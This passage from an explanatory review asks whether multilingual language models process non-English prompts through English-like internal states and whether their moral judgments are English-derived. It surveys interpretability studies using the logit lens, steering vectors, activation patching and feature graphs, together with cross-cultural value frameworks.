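# Do multilingual language models work through English, and are their value judgments English-derived?

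## What "working through English" and "English-derived values" mean

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Developers train it to predict the next word in a large body of text, and for most of the best-known models, most of that text is English. The usual case study is Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that its training text was 89.70 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. The Chinese text still came to about 2.6 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), which was enough for the model to handle simple tasks in Chinese.

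The imbalance raises two questions. The first, about mechanism, is whether the network turns a Chinese prompt into something like English, works on that, and turns the result back into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news article's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". The second, about values, is whether the model's answer reflects the norms of English-speaking societies when, for example, a man asks in Chinese whether he must move home to look after his ageing father.

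Evidence that a model works through English does not by itself show that its values are English-derived. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, write in their conclusion that an English-centred internal space "may" lead models towards Western-centric biases, and in their impact statement that biased behaviour is "likely". But their experiments use topic words and capital cities, and do not test moral judgment.

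### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one: 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model, 8,192 in the largest. This list is the hidden state for that position in the text. It then passes through the layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest), and each layer computes an update and adds it on:

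*hidden state after layer j = hidden state after layer j − 1 + update from layer j*

The list has the same length at every layer, which matters for the tools below. Each layer updates it using two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so the state for "he" can pick up who "he" refers to. A feed-forward block, whose individual units are the neurons, then transforms each position separately.

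After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2). This gives each token a score, called a logit, which is high when the token's row points in a similar direction to the hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

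In ordinary use, only the last hidden state is turned into a word. The earlier states are numbers, and nobody can tell by looking whether the numbers after layer 40 are "in English". Researchers concentrate on the middle layers because of what Schut and colleagues describe as the main current theory, in which the layers roughly divide the work. Early layers combine tokens into units (the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" become one basketball player), middle layers process those units, such as by retrieving a fact, and late layers determine the output token.

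### Tools that observe and tools that intervene

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), grades methods by how well they support causal claims. The main divide is between methods that only look at a model's internal numbers and methods that change those numbers to see how the output changes.

The logit lens reads a model's hidden states without changing them. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix and softmax to it as if it came from the last layer, which is possible because hidden states have the same length at every layer. Wendler and colleagues used it to find the English word "flower" inside Llama-2 while the model was translating French "fleur" into Chinese. The lens misses any part of the hidden state that doesn't affect the immediate next word, even if later layers need it. A variant, the tuned lens, adds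 a small trained correction for each layer. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because the training pulls every layer's reading towards the final, non-English output, which would hide the detour through English they were looking for.

A trained probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to recover a label from hidden states, such as the language of a text or whether it describes a harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which moral categories could be linearly decoded from hidden states, particularly in the middle layers. Probing is also only observational, so high accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and sometimes the accuracy is high because the probe has learned the task on its own.

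Steering intervenes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers get by subtraction, for example the hidden state for "love" minus the hidden state for "hate", or the average over many texts of one kind minus the average over texts of the opposite kind. During a run they add it to the hidden state,

*h ← h + γv*

where *v* is the vector and *γ* sets the strength of the push, and check whether the output moves as expected. A value vector is the same sort of object, built from text that upholds a value and text that violates it. Computing such vectors in two languages and measuring the angle between them is still observation; the intervention starts when someone adds one to a running model. Pushing too hard can carry the hidden states outside the range the model normally produces, and the text may then collapse into stuttering.

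Activation patching intervenes more precisely, by copying a hidden state from one run into another. In a well-known version, researchers ask a model where the Space Needle is, add noise to the name until "Seattle" stops being a likely answer, and then restore the clean hidden states one at a time to find which ones bring "Seattle" back. Zhang and colleagues consider this family of methods the gold standard for locating a cause, though the methods take a lot of computation and the patch can produce artefacts.

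In neuron analysis, researchers observe which neurons are active mainly for one language, and may then intervene by setting those neurons to zero. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, setting the Chinese-specific neurons to zero made a model answer in English. Without the intervention, a neuron's activity is weak evidence that it affects the output, since a later layer may cancel its effect.

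All these tools require access to a model's internal numbers, so most of the evidence below comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models studied mostly have roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). It is an open question whether the findings apply to the largest commercial systems, and outsiders mostly cannot check.

### Three hypotheses about the middle of the network

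Schut and colleagues list three hypotheses about where a multilingual model "operates":

- in a space centred on English, or on whichever language dominated its training;
- in a language-agnostic space, where "cat" and Dutch "kat" have the same representation;
- in a language-specific space, which the language of the input determines.

On the English-centred hypothesis, the model would represent the obligation of the man with the ageing father in a form close to the English word "duty" before answering in Chinese. On the language-agnostic hypothesis, it would reach the same internal state whether he asked in Chinese, French or English, and that state would not be specific to any of them. If the input language sets the space, his question in Chinese could activate a specifically Chinese notion of what sons owe, which an English translation of the question would never activate.

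The boundaries are less tidy than the list. Wendler and colleagues end up with concepts that lean towards English, which is a bit of both the English-centred and the language-agnostic view. Schut and colleagues argue for the English-centred space, but mainly for nouns, verbs and other words that carry the meaning of a sentence; grammatical words mostly behave differently in their data. The verb "operate" is slippery too. A model may encode a concept in several ways and use only one of them when it writes, so two teams can both be right about the same network, one describing what it encodes and the other what it uses. And the instruments do not agree among themselves: methods for identifying a model's internal language "systematically disagree", as Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) found in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*

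### Four things "English-derived" can mean

None of the three hypotheses is about values. To argue from them that a model's moral judgments are English-derived, we have to say which of the following we mean by "English-derived", because different evidence bears on each.

- *English-like form.* A middle-layer hidden state decodes into English words, or lies nearest to them. A logit lens is enough to show this.
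- *English-dependent route.* Changing English-specific parts of the model changes its answer to a non-English prompt. Only an intervention can show it.
- *Anglophone content.* The judgment matches the norms of English-speaking societies rather than those of the people who speak the prompt's language. Nobody needs to open the model to find this out, but they do need good data on what people in both places think.
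- *English source.* The model learned the judgment from English text, or from tuning (the later training that shapes how a model answers) done in English. The evidence has to come from the training data, or from comparing models with different training.

Suppose the man asks his question and a logit lens shows the English words "duty" and "parents" halfway through the network, which is English-like form. This may only mean that, after so much English training, those words are the nearest labels for the model's internal state for the obligation. If researchers switched off every English-specific neuron and the model still gave the same Chinese answer, there would be no English-dependent route. Wendler and colleagues interpret Llama-2's internal lingua franca as concepts "biased toward English", and they do not claim that the model translates into English and then works from the translation.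 Zhang and colleagues summarise the same work less carefully, as confirming that English serves as an internal pivot for reasoning.

Now suppose that switching off those neurons does change the answer. The route depends on English, but the original answer may have been that he should go home, as the Chinese tradition of filial piety (*xiào*) would advise. A route that depends on English can produce an answer based on filial piety, just as an English-speaking scholar can explain the tradition.

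There is some evidence that a model can be prompted in English without its content being equally Anglophone. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, gave three open-weight models everyday situations from 75 countries and compared the models' advice with documented local norms. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than those of the other countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Naming the country shrank the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The paper's sample scenarios are in English, so a single English sentence ("This interaction takes place in Indonesia") was enough to move the content a long way from the Anglophone default, though a gap remained.

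Suppose, finally, that the model answers that the man's life is his own and that money and regular phone calls are enough. If surveys show that this answer is closer to British or American opinion than to Chinese opinion, its content is Anglophone. Its source could still be Chinese, because the model might have learned it from young professionals arguing in Chinese about the same dilemma, or from Chinese-speaking raters who preferred that answer during tuning. English text can also have content that isn't Anglophone, such as a textbook on Confucian ethics written in English.

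Conversely, a model whose middle layers look language-neutral could still have English-derived values. Developers could tune it entirely in English, on American preferences, and the resulting values might be encoded in hidden states that no lens decodes as English.

### Two yardsticks for moral content

Judging content takes some way of describing moral outlooks that works across societies, and later experiments borrow two from psychology.

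Moral Foundations Theory holds that cultures build their different moralities on a small set of widely available concerns. It originally listed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to divide fairness into equality and proportionality, bringing the total to six. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

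The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges ten broad aims in a circle. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) lists them as achievement, power, self-direction, hedonism, stimulation, benevolence, universalism, conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz (2022) describes two conflicts that people everywhere experience, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between concern for others (self-transcendence) and self-enhancement.

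In Schwartz's terms, the man with the ageing father faces a conflict between self-direction and the values of tradition and conformity. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) sets out a refined version of the theory with 19 values, and Arif and colleagues attach values from this list to 3,495 of their 9,261 scenarios. In Moral Foundations Theory, the father's claim would fall under authority, a category that proved too coarse for one comparison of English and Chinese dilemmas. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) noticed that their English-language dilemmas were mostly about families and their Chinese ones mostly about institutions. They split authority into filial piety, which covers the family, and loyalty to institutions (*zhōng*), which covers society, and this improved their predictions of models' verdicts. They use the foundations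 to label what a dilemma is about and don't claim to measure personality.

Attempts to measure people's moral values have sometimes relied on English too. An early comparison of moral foundations in East and West, which Atari and colleagues criticise, drew all its participants from a Western academic website where they answered in English, and it found only small differences. The newer questionnaire was given in local languages. Even so, people who share a moral foundation can disagree sharply about particular cases. Atari and colleagues cite research among Brahmins in India who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so violated purity. Most Westerners would see nothing wrong in either. A model could therefore reproduce a population's average concern for purity quite accurately and still give wrong advice to a son in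 that situation.

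## The view that models decide in an English-centred space

On this view, a multilingual model forms its answer in hidden states that are closer to English than to any other language, including the language of the prompt, and switches to the output language only near the end of its computation. This was a reasonable guess before anyone looked inside a model. Users could already get better answers to non-English questions by telling a model to translate them into English first, and *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) notes that translation systems have often used a well-resourced language such as English as an intermediate step. A network whose training text is nearly 90 per cent English might learn to do the same without being told to, because it could then reuse in Estonian or Chinese what it had learned in English.

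### "Fleur", "flower", "花"

Wendler and colleagues were the first to test the guess that models work through English on a large model's hidden states. They used a logit lens, which returns tokens, but many tokens belong to several languages. For example, "an" is a common word in English, French and German. So they wrote prompts in which the next token was obvious and could belong to only one language.

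Chinese was their cleanest case because it doesn't put spaces between words and many of its words are a single token. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translation is also a single token, and found 139. For each pair, they used the lens to read the probability of both words, such as "花" and "flower", at every layer. The comparison would have been uneven if "花" had taken three tokens and "flower" one. Fewer German, French and Russian words are single tokens, so for those languages they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the right word, and excluded words that begin with the same token as their English translation (French "photographier", for example).

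They gave three tasks to all three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters:

- *Translation.* The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese equivalents, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank.
- *Repetition.* The prompt shows four Chinese words, each written twice, then a fifth written once.
- *Cloze.* After two solved examples, the model fills the gap in a Chinese sentence that says something like "A ___ is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens".

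English is neither the source nor the target language in any of these tasks. Yet the translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern at every model size. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and became the higher of the two in about the last five layers.

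The repetition task should not require a detour through English, because a model can copy a word without understanding it. In German, French and Russian, the probability of the English word still rose first, though less markedly. Chinese was the only language in which the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of the English word or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference. All the Chinese words they chose are single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian, and the model may take less of a detour when it has a single token for the whole word.

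The results for Chinese and Estonian don't fit the explanation that the English in the middle layers only reflects a shortage of tokens in other languages. The Chinese words in the translation and cloze tasks were also single tokens, but English still came first. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. In translation into Estonian, English came first again. Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family, gave the same results for Chinese.

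### How much of the hidden state the lens can see

All of this is evidence of English-like form. It could mean that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into English and then works from "flower", or something weaker. To find out which, Wendler and colleagues treated the hidden states of the 70-billion-parameter model as points in a space of 8,192 dimensions instead of using the lens.

They wanted to know how much of a hidden state bears on the next token at all, since that is the only part the lens can pick up. Their measure, which they call token energy, compares the direction of the hidden state *h* with the directions of the rows *u* of the unembedding matrix, one row per token:

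*E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) ÷ (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens)*

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A low *E* therefore means the lens misses most of the hidden state.

They use this measure and the lens to distinguish three phases in a translation into Chinese. In layers 1 to 40, the lens's prediction is close to random (about 14 bits of entropy, where 15 would mean all 32,000 tokens were equally likely), token energy is about 20 per cent, and no language leads. In layers 41 to 70, entropy falls to 1 or 2 bits and English leads, but token energy stays at about 20 per cent. In layers 71 to 80, token energy rises to about 30 per cent as Chinese replaces English as the leading language.

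The middle phase is the one that matters for the English-centred view. In this phase, the lens gives "flower" a high probability, but that prediction reflects only a small part of the hidden state. The rest could hold other information, such as the context and the fact that the answer has to be in Chinese. If the model had translated "fleur" into "flower" by layer 60, we would expect its hidden state to look like that of a model about to write "flower", with higher token energy, as happens at the end when the model is about to write "花".

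Wendler and colleagues illustrate their interpretation with a globe. All the tokens lie on the equator, with English words on one side and Chinese words on the other. The hidden state starts at the north pole, far from every token. In the middle layers it moves down towards a concept, and the tokens nearest that concept are English because the model was trained on much more English. In the last layers it moves to the Chinese side without first reaching the English word.

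Wendler and colleagues' paper founded the English-centred view, but they do not quite hold it themselves. They accept English as a pivot only "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Later papers tend to drop this qualification. *LinguaMap* (2026), for instance, cites them and Schut and colleagues as empirical confirmation that models such as Llama-2 reason in English-based spaces. Wendler and colleagues also call their tasks "toy-like", since each requires a single word with a single right answer. Bayazit and colleagues have since re-run the same three kinds of task with other probes.

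### From single words to sentences

Schut and colleagues make the stronger claim, arguing that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They also use a more natural setting, in which the model writes a sentence and many continuations are acceptable. They tested four models, whose developers list different numbers of supported languages: 23 for Aya-23-35B, eight for Llama-3.1-70B, five for Mixtral-8x22B, and only English for Gemma-2-27B. They tested these models in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin.

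Schut and colleagues chose 72 words, most ordinary ("animal", "money", "brother"), and had GPT-4o, a commercial model, write ten prompts and ten example sentences for each word in each language. Native speakers then corrected the prompts and sentences. A good prompt is open-ended. For example, "They adopted a" could continue with "animal" or "daughter". Each model generated 720 sentences, and for every word it wrote, the researchers checked whether an English equivalent had appeared in the logit-lens readings while the model was producing it. If so, they counted the word as "routed through English".

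When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat gliding over a calm lake, the English equivalents of "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared in its hidden states before it wrote the French words, but those of "du" and "le" did not. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own vegetables, "growing" appeared in the hidden states several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" (to grow). Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may therefore plan words ahead in English.

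The shares of words routed through English were as follows.

| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Some words look the same in two languages, which complicates this evidence. When a model writes "water" in Dutch, nobody can tell whether the "water" in its middle layers is English. Schut and colleagues mark such words separately in their charts, and 14 of the Dutch entries in their word list match English ones. Mandarin has no such overlap, so its column, which ranges from 0.41 to 0.71, is the most reliable.

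Tokenization could also affect these results. Mixtral-8x22B uses an average of 3.52 tokens for each Mandarin word in the list and has no single token for any of them, so the lens may well detect a whole English word more easily than a fragment of a Chinese one. But tokenization can't explain the widest gap in the table, which is between Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B. They split the Mandarin words almost equally finely (1.41 and 1.47 tokens on average), yet Gemma routes 71 per cent of its Mandarin through English and Aya routes 41 per cent.

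Training better explains that gap, since Aya's developers trained it for Mandarin and Gemma's did not. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) also summarises earlier work in which Chinese seems to take over the role of English in a Chinese version of Llama. Training doesn't explain everything in the table, though. Mixtral and Llama both support French and German, but Mixtral routes more of each through English. Dutch is not one of Llama's eight languages, yet it has the lowest share in Llama's row. Model size doesn't fit the results well either. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may route more through English because they have less room for separate representations, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and routes less on average.

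The counting method is generous. GPT-4o compared each word with a list of English words and fragments decoded from the layers and scored the best match from 1 to 5. A score of 4, "a close synonym", was enough to count as a match, and "how" counted for Dutch "waarop" (on which). Schut and colleagues checked 100 of these scores by hand. A more serious limit is that the method covers only English. It doesn't measure how often German words would appear in the layers when the model is producing Dutch, and without that figure it is hard to say how much English differs from other languages in this role.

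Much of the routing through English involves nouns and verbs. In Aya and Llama, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely pass through English, and Schut and colleagues conclude that models process grammatical words in the language of the prompt. This is an important limit on the claim that a model "thinks in English". We would also expect this if the English in the middle layers is related to meaning, because words like "du" and "le" have little meaning.

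### Steering in English

Schut and colleagues tested whether the English-like states affect the output by steering the models as they generated text. For each topic, they made a steering vector in each of the five languages from sentences with and without the topic word. They added this vector along with another that pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted an attempt as a success if the sentence contained the target word and didn't become repetitive.

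English vectors generally worked best. For example, a model writing in Dutch was easier to push towards the topic "animal" with a vector made from English sentences than with one made from Dutch sentences. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were shared, vectors from every language should work about equally well. These results are the best evidence for the English-centred view in either founding paper, because they show that pushing in an English-derived direction changes what a model says in another language.

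It has an alternative explanation, however. Write the two vectors as a shared part plus a remainder:

*v(English) = s + e₁*

*v(Dutch) = s + e₂*

Here *s* is the direction for "animal", which belongs to no language, and *e₁* and *e₂* are whatever else is left after the subtraction. A model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences more cleanly, so *e₁* would be smaller and the English vector would steer better, even though the steering comes from *s*, which both vectors share. The vectors are similar across languages, with a cosine of about 0.8. The remainder is partly language-specific, because adding a language vector brings them closer together, and Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that the space is not universal. But a language-specific remainder is compatible with a shared *s*. Separating the two explanations would require comparing vectors of equal quality,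 for instance by making the Dutch one from many more sentences. The advantage of English may also be small, since Schut and colleagues mention concurrent work in which English vectors did about as well as those in the target language, or slightly better.

Their last experiment used capital cities. If the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and the Dutch version is the sum of the same Ottawa part and a part for Dutch, then a blend of the two should still give Ottawa:

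*α · h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α) · h(English prompt) = h(Ottawa) + α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)*

It did, with accuracy generally between the accuracies in the two languages. On its face, this suggests that the languages share a store of facts. Schut and colleagues take it as evidence that the store is English-centred, because the models were most likely to give the blended answer in English.

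That inclination is weak evidence. Models often reply in English to people who write in another language, a fault known as language confusion, which Schut and colleagues list among their limitations and did not correct for. A general tendency to output English words would tip a blended state towards English wherever the fact was stored. Gemma's preferences look like such a tendency, since it was most likely to answer in English, then German, then French, then Dutch.

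### Whether closeness to English predicts right answers

If a model works in a space near English, it should do better on the non-English questions that it brings close to their English versions. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can you map it to English?*. They used multiple-choice questions with parallel translations, covering reading comprehension, story endings and everyday cause and effect. Among the questions that a model answered correctly in English, they compared those it also got right in another language, such as French, with those it got wrong in that language.

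One measure of closeness uses translated stories with two possible endings. For example, an English story begins "I am a cat" and ends with "Meow!" or "Woof!", and its French version ends with "Miaou!" or "Ouaf!". The question counts as aligned at a given layer if the hidden state for the English "Meow!" story is closer to the French "Miaou!" story than to the "Ouaf!" one, and the English "Woof!" story is closer to the "Ouaf!" story than to the "Miaou!" one. A stricter measure also requires each English story to be closer to its French counterpart than to the English story with the other ending. The third measure ignores the endings and tests whether a text is closer to its own translation than to any other text in the set.

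In Llama-3.1-8B, questions the model answered correctly were more aligned in 30 of 33 comparisons across languages, tasks and measures, but only eight of the differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two at the threshold used, so the effect is probably real but uneven. The largest difference was 14.4 percentage points, for German reading comprehension on the measure that ignores the endings. None of the differences for Portuguese, Italian or Thai were significant.

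The patching experiment is stronger evidence. Llama-3.1-8B had answered 148 reading questions correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. Ravisankar and colleagues ran each question in both languages, copied the hidden state from the English run into the Italian run at the same layer, and checked whether the answer became correct. Since an English state might simply encode the letter of the correct answer, they also copied in states from unrelated English questions whose correct answer had the same letter. Copying the matching English state at layer 14 of 32, at the next-to-last token of the prompt, corrected 68.9 per cent of the wrong answers, 41.2 percentage points more than copying an unrelated state. A good part of the improvement therefore came from the content of the question. Other languages showed the same pattern.

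These results fit the English-centred view, but they would also fit a shared space that the model reaches more reliably from English. The experiment didn't test whether copying a state from a correct Spanish run into a failing Italian run would work equally well. If it did, the repair would depend on the model having understood the question in the run that was copied, not on English specifically. Ravisankar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured alignment with English only, and at one point they describe what they copied as a "language-agnostic representation". The experiment also only repaired failed runs, so it doesn't show that the model goes through English when it answers an Italian question correctly without help, as an English-dependent route would require.

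Two other results share this ambiguity. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. According to *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, these models do better in a language the more its tokens go to the same experts as English tokens in the middle layers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that in R1-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the hidden states for widely used languages are closer to English than those for rarer ones, and interprets this as an "English-centered latent reasoning pathway". Both papers measure similarity to English. Languages close to English may also be close to each other, in which case English could be one well-developed member of a cluster rather than its centre.

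### What holders of the view infer about values

The inference from this to values is roughly as follows. A model picks its content words in a space close to English, and "duty", "shame" and "honour" are content words. A concept stored near an English word will carry English associations, so a judgment built from such concepts will lean towards the norms of English speakers, whatever language the model writes it in.

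Schut and colleagues find the most English in nouns and verbs, which gives the start of this argument some support. For the part about associations, Wendler and colleagues cite psycholinguistic research in which the same concept can have a different emotional value in different languages, and using one word for two concepts may affect how people think. They worry about metaphor, grammar, emotional stance and reasoning about time. Their co-author Robert West makes a similar connection in the ETH Board's *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, which discusses the dominance of English under the heading of monoculture and bias.

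The word list used by Schut and colleagues gives three Mandarin words for the English "brother", meaning elder brother, younger brother and brothers. In a Confucian family, elder and younger brothers owe each other different things, so a model that reduced the elder brother to the English "brother" halfway through would lose a fact that matters to the moral question. Even if a lens shows "brother" in the middle layers, the model may not have lost this fact. According to the geometric analysis of Llama-2, the lens misses most of the hidden state at that point, and the missed part could include the difference in age.

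Journalists and commentators have gone further. An essay in Asia Times cites the study by Schut and colleagues as showing that models routinely do their core reasoning in English, and says that readers get flawless text in their preferred language while "the underlying logic originates elsewhere". The essay also compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered questions in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility and *gotong royong*, an Indonesian tradition of mutual help. This is a sensible test for Anglophone content, but it can't show that an English-centred space produced that content, because outsiders can't access the hidden states of these three models and Schut and colleagues didn't study any of them.

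Neither founding paper tested a moral judgment. Wendler and colleagues asked for words like "flower", "ball" and "rock". The closest words to moral vocabulary in Schut and colleagues' work are "good" and "bad", and they accept "delicious" and "fun" among the English forms of "good".

A side result in their appendix bears on tuning, which is one way a model acquires its values. They counted how often vulgar words appeared in the lens readings. In Llama-3.1-70B the rate was 18.35 per cent for Dutch, compared with 8.13 for German and 6.25 for English. Its developers had tuned it for safety in English and German but not in Dutch. If Dutch sentences took their content entirely from an English space, the tuning in English should have reduced the vulgar words in Dutch too. Mandarin does not fit this pattern, since it had no safety tuning either but its rate was only 7.19 per cent. Still, Schut and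 colleagues conclude that models may need safety tuning in each language, which would be surprising if they made their decisions in English.

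## The view that models decide in a shared space that belongs to no language

People who hold this view accept most of what researchers have seen through the logit lens, but argue that the English words it shows are only the nearest labels for a state that the model would reach from any language. Their evidence is also better, because their best experiments change the hidden states and check what the model writes, while most of the case for an English pivot comes from reading hidden states.

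A broad version of this idea is called the semantic hub hypothesis, after a term from neuroscience. It holds that a model brings different kinds of input, including images and text in different languages, into one common space of meanings. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites logit-lens work by Wu and colleagues in which the middle-layer readings came out in English whatever the language or type of input. This could mean that the lens puts English labels on a common space, or that the model works through English. The lens can't distinguish between these, so Dumas and colleagues used an intervention. Wendler and his three co-authors on the original Llama-2 study all took part.

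### Copying hidden states between translations

The experiment uses activation patching on the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gives five solved translations and then a word to translate. In the main example, the source prompt ends with the German word for "book", to be translated into Italian, and the target prompt ends with the French word for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. The researchers ran both prompts, copied the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer at the last token of the target prompt, and let the target run continue. They did this one layer at a time for 200 pairs of prompts, and the model's output depended on which layer they patched.

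| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) |
| 12 to 16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) |
| 17 to 31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) |

Up to layer 11, the copied state contains nothing specific to the source translation, so the model completes the target prompt's task. Between layers 11 and 17, the copied state contains the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept "book", so the model takes the concept from the target prompt and writes "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), which is the wrong answer to both prompts. From layer 17, the copied state contains the whole answer to the source prompt.

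So in these translations, the model settles the output language a few layers before the concept. This order isn't general, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse.

"Book" in Chinese is the one combination missing from the table. To get it, the researchers copied states from a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, and replaced the states there from a chosen layer onwards. When the replacement began in any of the first 16 layers, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability. An experimenter can therefore change either the language or the concept without changing the other.

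### Averaging a concept over five languages

Two explanations fit these results. The model might store the concept and the language as separate parts of the hidden state,

*h = c + ℓ*

where *c* is the same for "book" in every language and *ℓ* depends on the language. Or it might bind each concept to its language, so that German "book" and Dutch "book" are different things inside the model, and translate by a separate step for each pair of languages. With ten languages, the second arrangement needs 90 translation steps, one for each direction of each pair. The first needs only ten, one to turn *c* into each output language.

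Dumas and colleagues separated the two by averaging. They took source prompts for the same concept with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, averaged the five hidden states at the word to be translated, and pasted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the parts are separate, the average is

*c + (average of the five language parts)*

and all of *c* survives. If concept and language are bound together, the average is a muddle of five different things and the translation should get worse.

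Averaging the states from prompts with different language pairs raised the probability of the right Chinese word above what a state from a single source prompt had given. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair produced no such gain, so the improvement comes from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. They found the same improvement in five other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Aya 23, whose developers trained it specifically to be multilingual.

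They also checked that the averaged state could support more than one word of output. They pasted it into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, then used a separate model to score how close the resulting definition came to real ones. Definitions from averaged states were slightly better than those from single-language states, and about as good as those the model wrote when prompted in the ordinary way.

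This is strong evidence against the idea that each language has its own store of concepts, at least for words like "book", but much weaker evidence against the English-centred view. If Llama-2 turned the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words into states close to English "book", the average of those states would also be close to "book", and the experiment would give the same result. None of the source prompts in the averaging test contained English, so an English prompt isn't needed to obtain *c*. But *c* itself may still be biased towards English, as in the globe picture from the original Llama-2 study. Dumas and colleagues present their results as consistent with that study.

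They also note that they used only very simple concepts, a limitation that matters for values. They did not test words that belong to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Their method probably could not handle such words, because it needs a word for the concept in every language being averaged.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

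Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has access to its own systems that outsiders lack. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. It is one of the few commercial models for which this kind of evidence exists.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to do several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which substitutes 30 million features for the model's feed-forward blocks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a language. The researchers graphed which features influence which others on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

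The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and most of these were active in all three languages. Language-specific features also responded to cues such as a French opening quotation mark and helped turn the concept of largeness into a word in the right language.

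Three swaps tested the separate parts:

- *Opposite to synonym.* The researchers suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a word meaning "small" in the language of the prompt.
- *Small to hot.* They replaced the size features on the word for "small" with temperature features, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
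- *One language to another.* They replaced the features that detect the language, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

The synonym features had to be amplified to an unnatural strength, six times their level in the prompt they came from. But the swap began to work at about four times their original level in all three languages. If French and Chinese prompts had to pass through a separate English stage before the features could act, we might expect those prompts to need more amplification.

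Even here, the sharing is only partial. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual in these graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The method also can't trace the important step from opposites to largeness, because that step runs through the attention blocks. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

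To find out how common shared features are, they took paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations and measured, for each layer and pair of languages,

*overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version*

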